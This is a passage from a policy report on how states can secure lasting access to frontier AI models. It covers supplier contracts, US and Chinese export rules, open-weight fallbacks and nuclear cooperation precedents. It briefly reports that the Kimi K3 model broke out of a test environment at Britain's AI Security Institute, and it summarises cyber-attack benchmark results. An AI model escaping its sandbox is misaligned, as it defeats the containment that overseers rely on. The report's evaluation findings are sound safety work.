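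### Withdrawal by the company and commercial failure

A company can also end access without any government's involvement. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China and other unsupported places that it would block their API access from 9 July. This gave them only about two weeks to find another supplier, though that was longer than the few hours between Lutnick's letter and the shutdown.

Some exclusions depend on ownership as well as location. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would no longer serve companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not support, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates. If a telecoms company ran a ministry's chatbot on Claude and a Chinese group bought 60% of that company, the ministry could lose its service even though neither its conduct nor its government's relations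 with Washington had changed.

Access could also end if the supplier ran out of money. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier developers commercially fragile because they have borrowed and raised far more than they earn and depend on investors' confidence. They think another company would probably buy a failing developer, and that the service's costs and pace of improvement would then change. A recipient's access would depend on whether its deal bound the buyer, which a memorandum without legal force would not do.

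The same remedy would not work equally well in all three situations. A company that has promised compensation has a reason not to stop serving a customer. If the company's home state orders it to stop, the contract may excuse it from paying, so the customer would need a promise from the state. If the company fails commercially, it may be unable to pay a valid claim, and a second supplier, or a copy of the weights and permission to run them, would be worth more to the customer than the claim.

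### Rules since June

The US government has since made its reviews of new models more regular, but has given allies no clear public assurance that it would warn or exempt them next time. An executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a federal review process that followed in August. Only participating companies will see its details, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. A regular review may make sudden withdrawals rarer, since officials can object before a release instead of three days after it. It could also delay foreign access to new models, and recipient states cannot plan for the review criteria because they are not allowed to read them.

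BIS issued a formal rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to compare chips. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule also covers data-centre customers that train or provide models for such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

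The controls apply to shipments and transfers of hardware, so they do not appear to settle whether an ordinary user abroad receives an "export" each time Claude or ChatGPT answers a question. BIS could therefore send another letter like June's, and a customer could challenge it on the same grounds. Favourable treatment for chips, such as the UAE received in July, would not have helped in June because the order applied to every country.

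The rule adds uncertainty for states that want to host their own service, because chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the operator starts renting enough of their capacity to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of whom the data centre serves. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). OpenAI might therefore not need a licence to bring chips into Singapore, though the Singaporean ministry that signed a memorandum with it would.

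## Companies and states as guarantors

The June 2026 shutdown showed that a company cannot keep a service running against its own government's orders. No single party controls every cause of failure, so a recipient has to ask which causes a proposed guarantor can address.

### Four tests

A reliable guarantor needs the legal capacity to make a binding promise and enough control over the supply to keep the service running or restore it. It also needs a reason to keep its promise when doing so becomes expensive, and something to lose if it doesn't, such as assets a court can reach or a reputation it values.

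A party can pass some of the tests for a guarantor and fail others. Freedom Holding, which sponsors ChatGPT licences for Kazakhstan's teachers, could guarantee their funding but has no control over ChatGPT.

### Companies

An AI company can sign a binding contract, but it is less clear how much a long one is worth. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021, so a ten-year guarantee would run for twice as long as the company has existed.

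The company has real but incomplete control over supply. It runs the model, but usually on chips and in data centres that depend on other firms, and it must always obey its home state's law. Buying through a larger company doesn't solve this. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that in June, customers who reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the duty to comply fell on the developer.

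A company honors a deal mainly for the income, so its promise is weakest where the customer pays very little, as under the one-dollar offers. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances are even less credible for AI than for satellite navigation, because AI companies also owe duties to shareholders and creditors.

Suppliers use their standard terms to limit what they can lose. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms allowed it to suspend the service, without liability for the consequences, if supplying a customer became illegal or materially more expensive. It could also end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's business terms allowed suspension where the law required it. Google Cloud promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, with exceptions for legal requirements, security risks and heavy costs. That notice applied to the service as a whole, and Google could retire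 a particular version of Gemini sooner.

All three companies capped their liability for most claims at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous year. If a supplier wrongly cut off a ministry that paid it $12 million a year, and the ministry had to spend $50 million rebuilding its systems, the ministry could recover at most about $12 million under this cap.

A large buyer can negotiate better terms, as the General Services Administration did for US agencies, but few foreign governments have published contracts that would show whether they did the same.

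### After a lawful order, an insolvency or a takeover

If the home state lawfully orders a company to stop, the customer would probably get no damages, even if the contract lacked those protective clauses. American and English courts generally excuse a party when the law governing its performance forbids it to perform. The customer could normally reclaim fees for service it did not receive, so the ministry paying $12 million a year would get back about $590,000 for an 18-day stoppage.

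An export order forbids the supplier to provide the model but usually does not forbid it to pay compensation, so the two sides could agree on a fixed sum for each day that an order keeps the service off. Few suppliers would agree to this without charging a lot for it. An order like June's cuts off every foreign customer on the same day, so the supplier would owe all of them compensation at once while also losing their business. An insurer covering these payments would also face all the claims at once.

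A supplier's insolvency is worse for a customer with hosted access than for one that holds the model's weights. In an American bankruptcy, the company can reject a contract that it finds burdensome, leaving the customer as an unsecured creditor with a claim for damages. But section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a licensee of intellectual property keep using it for the rest of the licence if it keeps paying. A ministry with a licensed copy of a model's weights could probably rely on this, though it would have no right to new versions or technical support. A ministry that only sends questions to the supplier's servers may have no licence for section 365(n) to protect.

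If a buyer takes over an AI company by purchasing its shares, the company remains bound by its contracts, though the new owner may use every exit clause in them. If the buyer purchases only the models and data centres, it takes on only the contracts that the seller transfers to it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms let them transfer a contract to a buyer of the business without the customer's consent. US federal agencies are better protected because American law bars contractors from transferring federal contracts without the government's consent. A recipient state could ask for the same right to refuse a transfer.

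### What the US government adds

A government can grant export licences, lend money and press other governments on a supplier's behalf. The United States offers all three through the American SI Exports Program. President Trump established it by executive order in July 2025 as the American AI Exports Program and has since renamed it.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies, each led by one American "anchor member", to offer complete packages to foreign buyers. Each package had to cover five layers: hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. A package received a presumption in its favour only if American content made up at least 51% of the hardware's value. US persons normally had to own at least 51% of the company behind the model.

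The agency received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups, which US diplomats will present to foreign governments from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports that nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. From 30 November, companies could also apply with a package for a specific deal, without covering all five layers.

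Designation under the programme gives suppliers priority in licence reviews and in referrals for federal finance. But under the call for proposals, even designated suppliers are not guaranteed an export licence, financing, or any particular form of diplomatic support.

Buyers get less protection. A group needs no particular legal structure, so there may be no single entity for a ministry to sue, and the anchor member's stated duties are to the programme. Applicants had to supply eight kinds of information, from ownership to target markets, but not a minimum period of supply or a plan for customers if supply stopped. They could ask for political risk insurance, but this conventionally protects an investor against the host country's government, while a ministry buying from abroad has more reason to want insurance against the US government.

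Responsibility may also be hard to trace within a package. Stan reports that Salesforce's package runs on its own models and other companies' models. If one of those companies withdrew, Salesforce could still sell a package, but perhaps without the model the buyer had chosen.

The rules do allow one arrangement that could help a recipient state. The call for proposals defines a "National Champion Enterprise" as a foreign company that supplies the main hardware or the AI model for a package in its own country. The Commerce Department will allow this only in exceptional cases, but the recipient would then have a supplier under its own law for part of the service. Press reports, including Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, have used "national champions" differently, to mean the American companies that Washington was expected to select.

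Outside assessments of the American AI Exports Program have been unenthusiastic. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (GPPi, 2026) described the programme in August as still in its inception phase. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use it for economic statecraft and not simply approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If the programme only approves such deals, a buyer gets little more than the company's own promise. OpenAI's memorandum with Chile has the programme's support but leaves access to technology for a later agreement.

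### Qatar's 300,000 chips

The US government has made one much more definite promise. On 23 November 2026 it announced an agreement under which the Commerce Department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allots up to 100,000 to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that US companies operate in the country. Qatar must meet requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks.

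This is a state's promise not to block something, and it has a number and an end date. The framework with the UAE, by contrast, committed Washington only to "facilitate" cooperation. If the department refused a licence for QAI's fifty-thousandth chip while Qatar was meeting its conditions, Qatar could point to the figure. But "up to" is open to dispute, the department announced no compensation for a refusal, and the promise covers chips but not models. American companies would also hold two-thirds of the chips.

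It can also be hard to know which part of a government can speak for the whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, released a rule on remote access to chips that was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A promise from the Commerce Department is therefore worth more if those bodies have also agreed to it.

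### The technology prosperity declarations

The United States signed broader declarations, each called a "Technology Prosperity Deal", with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea the following month. They cover joint research, standards and supply chains in AI and other technologies, and those with Japan and South Korea include cooperation on exporting AI. None of them is legally binding or promises the ally a supply of frontier models.

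The British deal also depended on progress with a wider trade agreement. In December 2025 the US suspended the British deal, reportedly because of disputes over matters such as food standards and Britain's tax on digital services, and talks have only partly resumed. A guarantee of AI access tied to a trade relationship could likewise be suspended over disputes unrelated to AI. The texts with Japan and South Korea would be no harder to suspend.

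Washington has so far not publicly promised any ally that it will not order a developer to cut off a model, or that it will give notice and pay compensation if it does. Such a promise would have mattered in June. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states seek published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, remedies, and a right to buy a fallback.

### Whether only the home state can guarantee access

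One could argue that only the home state can be a guarantor, because it can stop a hosted service at any time and no company or foreign government can prevent it from doing so. On this view, a promise from anyone else guarantees little because it leaves that risk open.

Anthropic complied with the June order within hours, so the first premise held, whatever the order's legal merits. That premise is weaker for a recipient with its own copy of the weights, because the recipient could keep running the model it already had.

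The second premise is mostly true. Courts may be too slow to help, as they were in June, but foreign governments have some influence. British lobbying failed in June but apparently helped in October. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that Dutch companies make essential chip equipment and Taiwanese companies make most of the world's advanced chips. A coalition that included both countries could make an order damaging for Washington, but it would risk a trade war to keep an AI service running.

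The third premise goes too far. Only the home state can promise not to block access, but the remedy that a guarantee needs can come from a party that cannot prevent the stoppage. Another state, for example, could promise money or a substitute service.

Even the home state's promise has limits. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty at home by passing a later statute, although the United States would still be in breach of the treaty internationally. A government may also refuse on principle to give up a power it might need in an emergency, but a guarantee doesn't require that. In the 1980s, US regulators encouraged healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules, which Congress later changed. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts, even though Congress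 was free to change the law. A home state could similarly keep the power to cut off an AI model and agree in advance to pay compensation if it used that power.

Another objection, that a state cannot compel a private company to keep a product running, is only partly right. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has let the US president require companies to put certain contracts first, and its definition of national defence includes critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations. The act might arguably cover a model running in a foreign power grid, but using it for a school chatbot would be hard to justify. Compulsion also works badly for a service that needs constant skilled attention, because engineers can leave even if an order keeps the servers on.

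A state can get a stronger guarantee by paying for it. It could reserve computing capacity years ahead and pay whether or not anyone used it. It could also buy a right to step in and run the service if the company failed, as public authorities often do in contracts for hospitals and railways. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for each GPU, reserving 1,000 GPUs for a year would cost about $17.5 million. That is a small sum for a government, though 1,000 GPUs would serve only a country's most important uses.

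### Four designs

The choice of guarantor comes down to four designs, which differ in the kind of failure that they cover.

| Design | Who is answerable | What it covers best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company contract | The developer or a reseller | The company's own decision to stop | Government orders and insolvency |
| State promise | The home state | Export orders and informal pressure | The company's decisions and failures |
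| Joint promise | Both | Either one stopping the supply | Insolvency, and a state willing to break its word |
| Reserve institution | A body with its own computers or weights | Sudden loss from any cause | Ageing models, limited capacity and dependence on consent |

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each year the home state has a 3% chance of blocking the service, the company has a 2% chance of choosing to stop it and a 1% chance of failing financially, and these risks are independent. The chance of ten years without a stoppage is then about 54%. A company contract that removed the risk of the company choosing to stop would raise this to 67%, a state promise that removed the risk of a block would raise it to 74%, and both together would raise it to 90%. Real promises would remove only part of each risk, but the example shows why a recipient should want both even if it trusts one party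 more than the other.

A joint promise by a company and a state needs careful drafting because each guarantor has an incentive to blame the other, as happened in June. The customer should not have to settle that dispute before being paid. The guarantors could accept joint and several liability, which would let the customer claim the full amount from either one and leave them to split the cost. Companies might resist paying first for their government's decisions.

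The fourth design gives the recipient something to use if access is withdrawn, but does not prevent withdrawal. States already keep reserves of nuclear fuel for a similar purpose. An institution could run its own data centre with licensed models, or have model weights held in escrow, where a third party keeps a copy and releases it under agreed conditions. Software buyers have long made such arrangements for source code, and section 365(n) also protects supplementary agreements of this kind when the seller goes bankrupt. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but an escrow agent would need to keep them for longer.

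Weights are useless without computers to run them. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run its large model Kimi K3, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and serving a whole government would take many times more. They estimate that a state's own system for running models would cost between tens and low hundreds of millions of dollars. A shared reserve could spread that cost among its members and rent out idle chips to tenants who agreed to give them up when a member needed them. The reserve would be much less useful if one order cut off all its members at once, because they would all need the chips at the same time.

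Location is the hardest problem. If the institution keeps the weights in the home state, the government can stop their release. If it keeps them abroad, depositing them may need the home state's permission, and thieves have another target. One answer is to store an encrypted copy abroad and divide the key among, say, five states, any three of which could unlock it. The home state would still have to consent, but at the time of deposit, while relations were good, rather than during a dispute. It would have to consent again for each new model, so the reserve might fall a year or two behind during a long dispute.

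A treaty that limits frontier AI adds a reason for caution about releasing weights, because a state that had agreed not to build frontier AI could modify the model in ways the treaty was meant to prevent. It would be safer for the treaty's institution to run the model and give members hosted access. Members would then depend on the institution instead of the company.

Belfield proposes a more ambitious body, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would itself train frontier models. Members would have a stake in the project as well as a claim on its output. But because the US would lead it, they would still need the same promise from Washington as any other recipient. The states most likely to forgo frontier AI under a treaty also might not be among the allies invited.

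## Offers from China and other suppliers outside the United States

Any guarantee of access to American models depends on the US government, whoever signs it. A state that refuses or loses the American offer has to rely on whatever it can get from other suppliers.

A broken promise does less harm to a state that has another good source of supply. In the earlier calculation, a state that would lose 50 if its supply stopped should give up its own AI programme only if it thought the chance of the supplier keeping its word was above 0.6. If another source could replace 30 of those 50, the threshold would fall to 0.5. The state could also bargain harder with its first supplier, because it would lose less by walking away.

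### What Beijing has promised

China directs its official offers mainly at developing countries. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a meeting in New York. Geopolitechs reports that the meeting drew representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the plan as five visions and ten actions. The plan's one measurable promise was to hold ten training seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. The Shanghai government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025) describes an event that October meant to help carry out the plan.

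The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs covers more subjects, including data centres and open-source software. Most of its proposals begin with "we need to", including one to "assist the Global South in truly accessing and utilizing AI". Because "we" means every country, the plan commits China to no more of this work than any other country. It also encourages leading AI countries to build infrastructure and joint laboratories with developing ones, but gives no amounts.

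China's president, Xi Jinping, made a more specific offer in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years. That is about seven places per country per year if shared among the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN. He also promised AI application centres with six blocs, including the African Union, and the use of a weather-warning system called MAZU in 30 countries. MAZU could save lives in flood-prone countries, but it can't do general tasks such as drafting letters or writing software. Xi did not promise anyone a general-purpose model or a set amount of computing power.

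The day before his speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. According to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), WAICO is outside the UN system, and its founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia. Its aims, as listed in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, are to promote cooperation and global governance, and neither obliges a member to supply anything.

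Membership may still help countries buy Chinese technology. In answers carried by the news site IT Home in October, China's commerce ministry promised "more convenience and support" for exports of technology that WAICO members need for training and sharing. Like the UAE's favoured status under American export rules, this would make export permission easier to get but would not require any company to sell.

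| Initiative | Models | Computing power | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building plan, 2024 | Cooperation only | Cooperation only | Ten seminars by the end of 2025 |
| Governance action plan, 2025 | Encourages open-source sharing | Encourages joint infrastructure | Encourages programmes, with no number |
| Xi's pledges, July 2026 | One weather-warning system, for 30 countries | None | 5,000 places over five years |
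| WAICO, signed July 2026 | Cooperation only | Cooperation only | Cooperation only |

In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks WAICO is more appealing than most of Beijing's earlier attempts at such bodies, because developing countries may find American frontier models too expensive. But she wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining ground. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences.

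China's economic planning agency also publishes examples of past cooperation. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the third annual collection has ten case studies. The agency chose the cases, so they are a poor guide to how often such projects fail.

### Malaysia's retraction and Singapore's national model

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would be the first outside China to run Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale. A Malaysian company, Skyvast, was to build the system, which would have 3,000 units by 2026 and run a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later without giving a reason. Malaysia's trade ministry then described the project as a private venture that the government had not endorsed. Huawei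 said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country.

Six days before Teo's speech, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export controls. The warning may have led to the retraction, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Malaysia's data-centre industry relies heavily on American chips, so the government had a good reason to avoid a quarrel. A state in that position can put its American supply at risk by accepting a Chinese offer, so the offer is worth less as an alternative than its price and quality suggest.

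Singapore's use of Chinese technology attracted much less trouble. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops the SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages. In November 2025 it released a version built with Alibaba's help on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. AI Singapore trained this version further on text in regional languages, and it can run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The project needed no Huawei chips, and Alibaba can't withdraw the model. However, the model is small and clearly not a frontier model.

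### G42, Mistral and Cohere

A state wary of both the United States and China has a few other suppliers. G42, the Emirati partner in Stargate UAE, also sells abroad. Its subsidiary Presight worked with Kazakhstan's digital ministry on Alem.cloud, a supercomputer that opened in July 2025. Its stated speed is two exaflops, or two billion billion operations a second, at low precision. About 500 of the H200 chips it uses would reach that speed, by Nvidia's ratings.

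Kazakhstan controls this machine in a way it does not control its ChatGPT licences. But Washington can restrict replacements for the Nvidia chips, and G42 needs American permission for its own. G42 therefore mainly offers other countries another way to get American technology, rather than an alternative to it. Kazakhstan has also joined WAICO, which suggests a state can deal with several suppliers as long as none of them objects.

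In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral. It gives the armed forces and several related public bodies access to Mistral's models and software on French infrastructure. Cohere, a Canadian company that signed one of the UK memoranda, signed another with the Canadian government in August 2025 to look for uses of AI in the public service. The government had earlier committed up to C$240 million towards computing power for Cohere in a data centre run by the American company CoreWeave.

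In both cases the customer is the supplier's home government, which could order the company to stop. Another country would have to ask France or Canada for the promise that the United States hasn't made. It might get a better answer, since neither government has cut off foreign users as the United States did in June 2026, but neither has had a model that alarmed its officials in the same way.

The models are also less powerful as measured by estimated training computation. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, find that both companies' models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold California's law uses to define a frontier model. This difference in power matters more for finding flaws in software than for summarising documents.

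### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

An open-weight model gives a state an alternative to negotiated access, because using it requires no agreement. Once a ministry has downloaded the weights, it can run the model without the developer's servers, so the developer has no account to close. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that withdrawing a model after its release would have no practical effect, because copies would remain online.

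If Beijing ordered the Chinese company Moonshot to withdraw its open-weight model Kimi K3, Moonshot could take down the download page. A ministry that already had a copy could still use it, and might be able to get another from someone else who had the model.

Open weights do not necessarily come with the training data or an unrestricted right to modify and redistribute the model (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A holder that breaks the model's licence could face a lawsuit, and its own government could ban the model, but neither would let the developer switch the model off remotely.

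Whoever holds a model's weights also needs computers to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them alone requires the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which leaves room for the text users send and for more users at once.

With a hosted model, the supplier's engineers repair faults, watch for misuse and improve the safeguards. A ministry running Kimi K3 itself would also need its own staff or a contractor to do that work. Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the model broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's staff specialise in such tests, and most ministries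 have nobody comparable.

### How far open models trail

The clearest published comparison from 2026 covers only cyber abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 against leading closed models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which runs any code the attacker chooses. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

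The other test was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through, in 32 steps.

| Result on the simulated network | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary foreign customers would get those models with the safeguards on, so the practical gap may be smaller for them. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench.

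These results do not measure how far Kimi K3 trails at teaching, translation or tax administration. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, judged in March that the top American models kept "a narrow lead in capabilities", but that is a general assessment, not a test result. Training computation is an unreliable measure of capability because developers have learned to get more from the same computation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP. That is about Belfield's figure for GPT-4, yet Chinese models released in 2026 are far better than GPT-4 was.

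### Beijing's draft export controls

A state that uses Chinese weights depends on China for the next version. According to Transpacifica, Chinese laboratories provide nearly all the world's up-to-date open language models. In July 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had met leading developers to discuss limiting foreign access to both closed and open models.

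A formal proposal followed on 16 October. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training, at least two trillion parameters, or a world top-ten ranking for certain capabilities. By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had met the first test by late October, and four, including Kimi K3, had met the second. The third could cover many more models, because the draft does not specify which rankings count.

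The draft exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases. But officials could later begin to refuse these licences. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

China's draft export rules favour the access that is easiest to end. Foreign customers could use a restricted model through an API or a website without a Chinese export licence, but installing it on computers abroad would count as an export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that a Chinese company might get an automatic licence if it owned the overseas infrastructure. A ministry abroad would thus need Beijing's permission to get its own copy of an unpublished Chinese model, but not to use the model on a Chinese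 company's servers.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal. One part, a requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies, has applied since 16 October.

Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. The draft rules may not be the only cause of these changes. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed before April, apparently for business reasons, and Schaefer points out that rising training costs make closed models more attractive because companies can charge for them. Singapore will still have its current Qwen-based model, but it can't build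 the next one on weights that Alibaba doesn't publish.

Beijing also has reasons to keep allowing the release of open weights. Schaefer describes the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and a ban on releasing them would waste that chance.

### Whether open weights make guarantees unnecessary

If nobody can recall a downloaded model, a state that forgoes developing its own AI might not need anyone's promise of access. Under the earlier calculation, this is true if falling back on open weights after losing access to American models would be worth at least as much to the state as developing AI itself. The state would then lose nothing by forgoing development, however unreliable its supplier.

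Most states have little prospect of building a frontier model, so they would give up little by signing a treaty, and a year-old open model may well make up for it. Such a model is less likely to make up for what the few states that could build a frontier model would forgo, and those are the most important states to persuade.

The treaty could also restrict the fallback. Scher and colleagues' draft would leave released models in use, but its training limit is about a twentieth of the largest Chinese runs, so nobody could lawfully train a successor at a similar scale. Holding Kimi K3's weights alone would take more H100s than the draft allows outside a monitored facility, so a state could run it as a fallback only under the treaty body's monitoring.

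Under such a strict treaty, an old model would fall behind much more slowly, because everyone would have stopped training larger ones. A looser treaty could be worse for the old model's holder. If the treaty let a few states continue at the frontier but barred them from publishing weights, the forgoing states' copies would age while the leaders' models improved. The leaders would have a serious reason for such a ban, since forgoing states could modify published weights.

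Washington could make Chinese weights harder to use even without a treaty. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, American officials accused Moonshot of training it on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5 and suggested restricting access to Chinese models. Moonshot denies the accusation, and the researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the dates make it unlikely. The suggested restrictions concerned American users. If Washington extended them to foreign governments that buy American AI, those governments would face Malaysia's problem with software as well as chips. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

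Open weights are most useful to a state that prepares before it needs them. It could download a good model now, test it on government work, and reserve enough chips to run it for hospitals and the tax office. That would not replace a guarantee of frontier access, but it would limit the damage if the guarantor failed to provide that access.

### Verdicts on the ten terms

The table compares China's official offers with what a state gets by downloading a typical open-weight model.

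| Term | China's official offers | A downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | Vague: no body is answerable if a programme fails | Withheld: licences usually exclude the developer's liability |
| Beneficiary | Offered in outline: developing countries, without a list | Offered: anyone who accepts the licence |
| Service | Offered for training and MAZU; vague for general models | Offered: one fixed model, with no right to the next |
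| Quantity | Offered for training, at 5,000 places; vague for computing | Offered: as much use as the holder's own chips allow |
| Price | Vague | Offered: the weights are usually free, but the chips are not |
| Duration | Offered for training, at five years; vague otherwise | Offered: usually no end date |
| Conditions | Vague | Offered: the licence sets them |
| Suspension | Vague | Offered: the developer cannot switch off the copy |
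| Remedy | Vague | Withheld: the holder has no claim to a replacement |
| Publication | Offered for the 2025 plan and Xi's speech; vague for later projects | Offered: the licence is public |

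## Comparison with US nuclear cooperation agreements

Open weights let a state keep a model it already has, but it still needs another country's cooperation to get newer ones. States that buy reactor fuel abroad have been in a similar position for more than sixty years. The UAE, one of these states, promised the United States that it would not make its own fuel. Its agreement is the closest precedent for a state that gives up developing its own frontier AI in return for access to another country's.

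### What American law requires

A Section 123 agreement is a binding US agreement on civil nuclear cooperation, named after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The United States must have one with a country before American companies can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025). There are 26 such agreements, covering 50 countries, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

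Congress wanted these agreements because a civil nuclear programme can help a state build a bomb. Most power reactors use uranium containing 3% to 5% of the isotope uranium-235. The machines that enrich uranium to that level can also enrich it to the roughly 90% needed for a weapon. The other route to a bomb is reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*, sets nine conditions for a nuclear cooperation agreement. The recipient must keep everything it receives under safeguards, even after the agreement ends. Safeguards are inspections and record-keeping that would reveal a diversion to weapons. The recipient must also guard nuclear material against theft and may not use it for any military purpose. It needs American consent to pass items to anyone else, to enrich or reprocess the material, and to choose where it stores plutonium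 or highly enriched uranium. Many of the same rules apply to plants that the recipient builds with sensitive American technology.

Under these agreements, a state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those that don't involve the United States. The United States may also demand back the material and equipment it supplied if the recipient sets off a nuclear explosive or ends its safeguards agreement.

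Seven of the nine conditions require a "guaranty" from the recipient. None obliges the United States to supply anything. A 123 agreement makes exports possible, but the seller still needs an export licence and a contract with the buyer.

### Review by Congress

The president sends Congress the text of the agreement with an assessment of whether it would help the spread of nuclear weapons. The foreign affairs committees have 30 days for consultation, and the agreement can take effect after another 60 days unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Since the president can veto the resolution, opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers. But if the president has exempted the country from one of the nine conditions, Congress must vote in favour of the agreement before it can take effect.

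The congressional review period counts only days of "continuous session", which exclude long recesses. President Obama submitted the UAE agreement on 21 May 2009, and the review ended on 17 October, almost five months later. The two governments brought the agreement into force that December by exchanging diplomatic notes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program* (2009).

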